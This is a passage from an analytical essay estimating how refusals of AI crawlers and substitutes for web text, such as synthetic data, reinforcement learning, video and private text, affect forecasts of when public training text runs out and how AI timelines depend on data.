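| 7% | Tokens in whole corpora under a robots.txt ban, top estimate, April 2024 | 1 month |
| 20% | FineWeb-Edu tokens on popular sites that CCBot could no longer fetch, August 2025 | 3 months |
| 28% | Tokens in C4's head domains under a ban on at least one crawler, April 2024 | 4.5 months |
| 45% | Tokens on sites whose terms restrict the use of their data, April 2024 | 8 months |

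The last row applies only if developers honour every clause against scraping. Sites would have to withdraw about 58% of all usable text to bring the date forward by a full year.

These shifts are small compared with the other uncertainties. The high end of the plausible range for the effective stock is ten times the low end, which moves the date by 2.6 years. Even a technical choice can matter more than refusals. The result counts the team got through Google's programming interface were about twice those on the ordinary results page. Using the smaller counts would have halved the stock and brought the date forward by more than nine months.

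Losing any single site would barely change the date when public text runs out. The team estimated that Reddit holds about 600 billion tokens, and a rougher estimate from its 26 billion posts and comments gives about a trillion. If all of Reddit moved behind a login, and all of it had been good enough to train on, developers would lose about 1% of the 100 trillion distinct usable tokens, and public text would run out four days sooner.

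The result is more sensitive to how fast training sets grow. Losing 28% of the text brings the limit forward by just over six months at the low end of the team's range, 0.27 OOM a year, and by three and a half months at the high end, 0.48. If training sets grew by only 30% a year, the same loss would bring the limit forward by about 15 months. Slower growth postpones the limit but increases the effect of each refusal, because developers would take longer to use up the missing text.

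### What the calculation leaves out

Refused pages are probably better than the rest, but the formula assumes they are equally good. Suppose a developer would keep 20 of every 100 pages and sites refuse 7 of the 100. If all pages were equally likely to be useful, the developer would lose one or two good pages. But if five of the seven refused pages were good, the developer would lose a quarter of its usable text, which would then run out about four months sooner instead of one. The actual loss is probably between these two, since head domains and reputable news sites refuse more often than the rest of the web.

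Epoch AI made a similar point about copyright in its August 2024 article. It thought legal restrictions were unlikely to reduce the total volume of text much, partly because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and large publishers could sell licences. It expected more harm to quality, because the restrictions would affect books and reputable news outlets most.

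Archived copies reduce the effect of refusals, because developers can still train on them, whereas the formula removes a refusing site's entire history. If the stock of human text grows by 5% a year, then by 2028 about 18% of it will date from after spring 2024. If refusals keep developers away from 28% of that newer text and none of the older text, they remove 5% of the whole, which brings the date forward by less than a month. How far the date moves therefore depends heavily on whether developers apply new refusals to old copies, as the Apertus team did.

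The formula also assumes that the stock of text stays constant while training sets grow. If the stock grew 10% a year, losing 28% of it would make text run out about five months sooner instead of four and a half, so this assumption hardly matters.

Using a single date for every developer is a bigger simplification, because sites refuse some companies much more than others. In the 2024 audit, bans on OpenAI's crawlers covered 25.9% of the tokens in C4's head domains, compared with 4.1% for Meta. If those shares held across the whole stock of public text, OpenAI would reach its limit about four months early and Meta about two weeks early. A company that buys licences regains some of the text it was refused.

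Developers without their own crawlers would run out of public text sooner, whether or not sites refuse AI crawlers. Common Crawl's archive holds 130 trillion tokens, about a quarter of the raw text on the indexed web, so a developer that depends on it would run out about a year and a half before one that could crawl everything. Few such developers train on enough text for this to matter yet. Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Instella-MoE, whose developers drew on publicly documented datasets, was trained on less than half that.

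The date is also a poor measure of how much new text developers lose, and new text is the main thing a refusal stops them from collecting. If the web has 100 trillion different usable tokens and grows by 5% a year, it gains about 5 trillion a year. Refusals covering 28% of new pages would withhold 1.4 trillion of those. Developers would lose more than a quarter of each year's new text, but the forecast would move by no more than a few days for each year of refusals. The model counts old and new tokens equally, so a report on this week's election adds no more to the stock than an equally long product description from fifteen years ago.

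## Do AI timelines still depend on the supply of human text?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, such as doing all the programming at an AI company. Most timelines published since 2024 depend only weakly on public text, because developers now train models on much besides web pages. If public text ran out, the forecast milestones would probably slip by months, and by years only if the main substitutes failed too, which a minority of forecasters think possible.

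### Text that models write

A developer can have one model write text and train the next model on it. Models already produce enough text for this. OpenAI said in early 2024 that it generated about 100 billion words a day, according to Nicola Jones's December 2024 feature in Nature. That is more than 36 trillion words a year, comparable to the largest training sets developers have disclosed.

Quality is harder to achieve in model-written text, because a model can draw only on what it has learned. If its training data didn't cover a rare hub gear, it will leave the gear out or invent the details. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of scaling suggests using more computing power on each sentence. A model that reasons step by step uses about ten times the computing power to answer, and it answers about as well as a model trained with ten times as much. Its answers could then serve as training text for a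 model of that larger size.

If a model writes the training text for a larger one, the writing can take about as much computation as the training. Suppose the smaller model has N parameters and learned from D tokens, so its training took 6 × N × D operations. A model with ten times the computing budget needs 3.2 times as many parameters and tokens, or 60 × N × D operations. The smaller model uses about 2 × N operations to write one token, or 20 × N with step-by-step reasoning, so writing 3.2 × D tokens with reasoning takes about 63 × N × D. The total computation therefore doubles. With computing budgets growing fourfold a year, a developer would reach each model size about six months later than it would with enough human text. Epoch AI called the method speculative because nobody had shown it working at scale in pretraining a leading model.

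Rewriting real pages is cheaper and less risky. A model can turn a rambling forum thread into a clear question and answer or a short textbook passage, and the facts still come from the people who wrote the thread. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, tested this on encyclopedia text for *Kimi K2* (2025). A model trained on ten repetitions of the original text correctly answered about 24% of a set of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewrites answered about 29%. Models seem to learn a fact better from varied wording than from repetition, but rewriting adds no new facts.

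Data Stewards (2026), in a commentary on Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*, relays a similar finding for pretraining in general. Mixing synthetic and real text can speed up training, but the resulting models do not surpass those trained on good real text. Training on synthetic text alone works only for small or narrow models. *Kimi K2* fits this account, since its rewrites extended a supply of human text rather than replacing it. According to *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025), one reason for the limit is that models write less varied language than people do.

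### Model collapse

Repeated training on model output can make models steadily worse, an effect called model collapse. Rare cases disappear first. Suppose one in every 1,000 replies about hub gears mentions an unusual hub without yellow lines. A model learns that proportion exactly and writes 1,000 replies of its own. The chance that none of them mentions the unusual hub is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those replies won't learn that the hub exists, and neither will a model trained only on its output.

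Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Image models can degrade too. *Nature* describes a face generator that began to draw strange hash markings on faces after training partly on synthetic pictures.

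The collapse is severe when each generation's output replaces the human text. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in each round, their models deteriorated only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the original data and added each generation's output to it. In the simplest mathematical case, the error never exceeded about 1.6 times the first model's, no matter how many generations followed. When new output replaced the old data, the error grew without limit. In the hub-gear example, keeping the 1,000 human replies and adding 1,000 synthetic ones leaves one mention of the unusual hub in 2,000 replies, so a model can still learn it.

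Web crawls are more like the experiment that kept the old data, because new AI-written pages are added to the archive without replacing the human pages from earlier years. Developers also filter what they collect. Collapse is therefore unlikely to stop progress, but a milder version could affect rare subjects. If the few sites that cover unusual hubs refuse crawlers, most of the remaining pages about them may be AI-written and leave out the same details.

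### Tasks with checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer might ask it for a program that calculates the gear ratio of a bicycle with 46 teeth at the front and 18 at the back. A checking program accepts the attempts that return 2.56, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely. The method works because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one, so a developer can generate thousands of attempts and discard the failures.

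A small amount of human writing can support a large amount of training. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its reasoning model R1. The model's attempts at those problems came to trillions of tokens, or very roughly 100,000 for every human-written token.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that results on a wide variety of such tasks improve with the logarithm of training time, as in pretraining. Under that pattern, each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the training time, but the gains continue. He has a commercial interest in saying so, though other companies have published the same pattern for mathematics contests.

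Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mainly brings out ones it picked up from text. *AI in 2030* cites an early 2025 experiment by Yue and others that points towards the second view. If that view is right, reinforcement learning still depends indirectly on the web, because it can only improve abilities the model already learned in some form from its pretraining text.

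### Paid experts and practice environments

Developers also pay people to write what the web lacks. A lawyer might draft a contract dispute along with the points a good answer must cover, or a programmer might write a hard problem and its tests. Other suppliers build practice environments that simulate workplaces. One could copy a bicycle shop's order system, with a customer who wants a refund and a program that checks whether the customer got the right amount.

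In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue estimates that the industry spends roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, excluding developers' internal work. That is nearly eight times what all of FineWeb would cost at the rate implied by Reddit's deal with Google. DePue expects spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. That forecast comes from someone who argues that data companies are an excellent investment, but growth is plausible because $7 billion is still small beside computing costs. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

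The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, asked Amodei why developers teach models particular office programs if the models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on a broad range of tasks. He recalled that OpenAI's first GPT model was trained on a narrow set of stories and did poorly on other kinds of text. Its successor was trained on pages from all over the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen. He expects practice on many kinds of task to have the same effect. If he is right, developers need examples from a broad sample of work, not from every job.

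### Images, audio and video

Models can train on images, video and audio as well as text. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the web holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Based on how compactly software can encode a picture, it used 22 tokens as a central guess for each image or second of video. That gives about 440 trillion tokens, close to its estimate for all the text on the indexed web. Audio adds perhaps 50 trillion to 100 trillion.

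The total depends heavily on the guess of 22 tokens per image, since the plausible range is 2 to 290. At those extremes, the same pictures and videos amount to 40 trillion or 5,800 trillion tokens. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that this material would plausibly triple the available data, and in 2025 that it might multiply it by ten or more. At the growth rate in the exhaustion forecast, tripling the stock postpones the limit by about 15 months, and a tenfold increase by just over two and a half years.

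Those dates are based on the assumption that a token of video teaches a model as much as a token of text, which is doubtful. A model trained on a million hours of cycling video may get better at recognising a hub gear without getting better at contract law. Villalobos and colleagues list transfer between types of data as a possible way past the limit, but Epoch AI found too little research to say whether it works. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, took the opposite view from most language-model developers, arguing that language alone would never produce human-level AI. He calculated that a four-year-old child has taken in 50 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model takes in from text.

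### Private text

Emails, chat messages and company documents hold far more text than developers now use. Villalobos told *Nature* that such sources probably contain another quadrillion tokens. Much of it is duplicated or of low quality, so he thought it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, even if one developer could lawfully use all of it.

No developer can use all private messages, because competing companies hold them. This is one reason Villalobos and colleagues left private text out of their forecast. *Nature* reports that the video-calling service Zoom rules out training on customers' content, while the transcription service Otter trains on recordings after removing identifying details. Chatbot companies can also train on their own users' conversations, as far as their terms allow.

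DePue thinks the most valuable missing information sits inside organisations or in people's heads, such as how an accounts department actually closes its books. He expects developers to license or buy it. One reader replied under the post that companies with such knowledge will demand contracts under which the developer keeps nothing, because selling it would give away their advantage over competitors. This objection is strong for knowledge that earns its owner money, but weaker for the records of a failed company or a public body.

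### More from the same text

Epoch AI's estimate of when human text will run out already accounts for training on the same text several times, so repetition doesn't push the date back any further. Repetition could still help a developer that loses a lot of text because sites refuse its crawlers. According to Villalobos and colleagues, either repetition or adding more computer code could make up for losing as much as three-quarters of a text budget.

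Better training methods could bring further gains. *Nature* cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Models may also be able to learn from much less data. LeCun calculated that a person would need 170,000 years to read what a large model reads, yet people learn to reason from a tiny fraction of it. Amodei calls this gap a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter, because a trained model learns quickly from the text it is given in a conversation.

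DePue replies that efficiency cannot supply information that nobody has written down. A perfect learner with no text about a new hub gear would still not know how to adjust it. His point is sound for facts but weaker for skills, which a model can practise.

### What the forecasts assume about data

In 2023 Dario Amodei put a 10% chance on AI progress stalling for lack of data, according to Villalobos and colleagues. That probability can't be converted into a delay in months. In August 2023 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, on a naive view, developers were not far from running out of data, but that he did not expect this to happen. A year later he listed data quality among the supposed barriers that researchers had got around each time, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

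By February 2026, Amodei gave 90% odds that AI would match "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed most of the remaining 10% to outside shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed chip factories, and to doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check. He did not mention a shortage of text in explaining those odds. His company depends on investors who believe in continued progress, so his confidence is weaker evidence than the change in what he worries about.

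In 2024, Epoch AI compared four limits on AI training: data, electricity, chips, and latency (the unavoidable delay as thousands of chips pass results to each other). For each one, it estimated the largest training run possible by 2030.

| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data of all kinds | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
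| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Together, the four limits allowed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which would continue the past trend. Epoch AI expected electricity to run short first, then chips, and called data the most uncertain of the four.

Epoch AI's ranking of the limits on AI training depends on counting pictures and video as data. With text alone, it estimated the largest efficient run at 8 × 10²⁸ operations, which would make text the tightest limit. That is 2.5 times smaller than the next tightest limit allows, a gap equal to eight months of growth at four times a year. If refusals also removed 28% of the text, the largest efficient run would shrink by almost half, equal to another six months of growth. In this analysis, a shortage of web text with no substitutes would therefore bring the slowdown forward by a little over a year. With even moderate help from pictures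 or synthetic text, the shortage would make no difference before 2030.

In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI is more confident. It expects computing power to keep growing even after public human text runs out, "as long as either multimodal data or synthetic data proves tractable and worthwhile". Multimodal data includes pictures, audio and video alongside text. The report gives no probability that both will fail. Its evidence for synthetic data is mostly that leading models are widely believed to rely on it heavily. That suggests synthetic data is useful, but it is weak evidence of how long the gains will last.

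*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within a few years. The leading company in the scenario trains on synthetic data and pays billions of dollars for recordings of people doing long tasks, so a shortage of web text never slows its progress.

The same group's later forecasting model doesn't include data as a separate quantity. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, explains in its mid-2026 update that the model implicitly assumes progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, gives this as one reason he expects later dates than the model gives. He guesses that modelling data properly "would lengthen timelines a bit", mainly where developers can't rely fully on synthetic data.

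A simpler version of the model suggests how much "a bit" could be. It projects when AI will speed up programmers enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a twofold speed-up in mid-2026 and a twentyfold one at that milestone. The speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate and has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months each, which puts the milestone in spring 2028. If a data shortage stretched each doubling to six months, the milestone would arrive about four months later. The six-month figure is an illustration, not the group's estimate.

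Other changes have moved the group's dates much more. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted smaller gains from AI helping with research before then. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The reasons, none of which concerned data, included faster growth in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete and the impressive performance of a new Claude model.

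A rival model also leaves data out. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters where the AI Futures Project's has 33. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, assumes that research effort R depends on labour and computing power:

R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ

Here L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI can do, C is computing power, and α and ζ set how much each counts. As f rises, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, and research speeds up. A shortage of text could affect the model's results only indirectly, by making each unit of research less productive. METR's author spent about 15 hours on the model and warned that some of its assumptions could change.

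The research organisation Forethought defends leaving data out in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*. It argues that software progress means getting the same abilities from less computing power and less data, so an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, does not need growing datasets. It accepts that data shortages would slow the explosion. The paper is right about what software progress is, but past progress took place while datasets were growing quickly, so nobody knows how fast it would have been without that growth.

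*Slowdown After 2028* makes the strongest case that text still matters. It forecasts that computing power for training will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, just as natural text runs out. If practice on checkable tasks mostly brings out what pretraining has already taught, and models have not reached a crucial threshold by then, roughly six years' worth of progress could take 20 to 25 years.

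A shortage of text would then matter a great deal, but only because the other sources of AI progress had stalled too. The argument depends mostly on growth in computing power slowing down. That slowdown had not begun by November 2026, when Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

### Progress since 2024 as a test

Sites began refusing AI crawlers in large numbers in 2023, and disclosed training sets stopped growing in spring 2025. If either change had held back the leading models, their scores should have started to flatten.

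Measured AI progress has not slowed as websites have restricted crawlers. Epoch AI's capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and a data insight it published in September 2026 found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 and ahead of the earlier trend. A shortage of training text that had set developers back six months would have left the best score about seven points below the trend.

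Some researchers said in 2024 that the data bottleneck was already starting to have an effect. Shayne Longpre, who led that year's audit of refusals, told *Nature* in December that he strongly suspected it was. The bottleneck may have affected smaller developers, but two years of steady gains are good evidence against a large effect at the leading companies.

The index is much weaker evidence about what will happen when text runs out, because on Epoch AI's own forecast it has not run out yet. The leading companies may also have kept enlarging their training sets without saying so. Amodei said in February 2026 that pretraining was still giving gains, so web text had not stopped being useful. Benchmarks also need questions with definite answers, which models can practise, so an index built from them would rise even if models were not improving at tasks without definite answers, like writing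 a good obituary.

### Has the shortage moved to hard tasks?

DePue accepts that reinforcement learning gave developers a reprieve but argues that it is ending. The web supplied plenty of mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers, but developers are "quickly running dry of hard tasks". A model learns from a task only if it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As models improve, they solve the old problems every time, so developers need a constant supply of tasks just beyond what their best model can reliably do. Fewer and fewer people can write them.

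He concludes that AI will automate the economy only as fast as developers can collect data about it. In his view, models would already be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good material for those fields. He thinks OpenAI leads in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each focused on collecting text and tasks for that field.

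How much this delays AI depends on whether skills carry over from one field to another. Amodei says Anthropic already sees substantial carry-over, including from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it can't. If so, a model trained on tasks in law, programming and chemistry may need few examples from accounting. DePue thinks each field needs its own coverage, and that the last few per cent of a job, including its unusual cases, is the most expensive part to collect. The uneven abilities of current models support his view for now, but they would also be uneven if skills did carry over, just more slowly than models learn them through direct practice.

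Epoch AI's 2025 report partly supports DePue. It predicts that as scaling continues, hard problems with easily checked solutions will become more valuable, as will text that fills gaps in a model's knowledge. But developers can relieve a shortage of tasks by paying engineers to write more, whereas nobody can write more of the 2015 web. Models may also come to write and test tasks for each other. A shortage of tasks would therefore first raise costs, and later delay progress if costs grew faster than developers' revenue.

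Websites that refuse AI crawlers contribute little to this shortage. Programming forums were a useful source of problems with agreed answers, but most of those threads are in old archives, and paid experts now supply the hardest tasks.

### Where public writing may still matter

No substitute for human text can supply news, but a chatbot can search for it when someone asks. Epoch AI's 2025 report notes that text available through search becomes less important to collect for training as models get better at using it. Search fails where publishers also refuse the programs that fetch pages for users, though that would hardly affect a forecast of when AI can do a programmer's job.

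Learning a new product or programming language takes both new information and practice. Epoch AI points out that coding assistants do worse in languages with less public code. An AI developer can let a model practise in a new language if it has a working compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run and reports errors. But the model would lack the warnings that programmers used to post on Stack Overflow about features that compile but fail later.

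Fields without checkable answers are the hardest case. Amodei's examples are planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and writing a novel. No program can score these quickly, so a model has less to practise on and depends more on examples of people doing them well. Another model can act as the judge, but it learned to judge from human writing. For such work, the essays, reviews and arguments that people publish may matter far more than their share of the tokens suggests. The exhaustion forecasts don't account for this because they count every usable token equally.

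The cycling forum has some of this value too. A model can calculate gear ratios without the forum, but no program could check its answer to whether a hub gear is worth the extra weight for someone who commutes over a steep hill in the rain. The best evidence on that question is what several hundred cyclists wrote after trying one.
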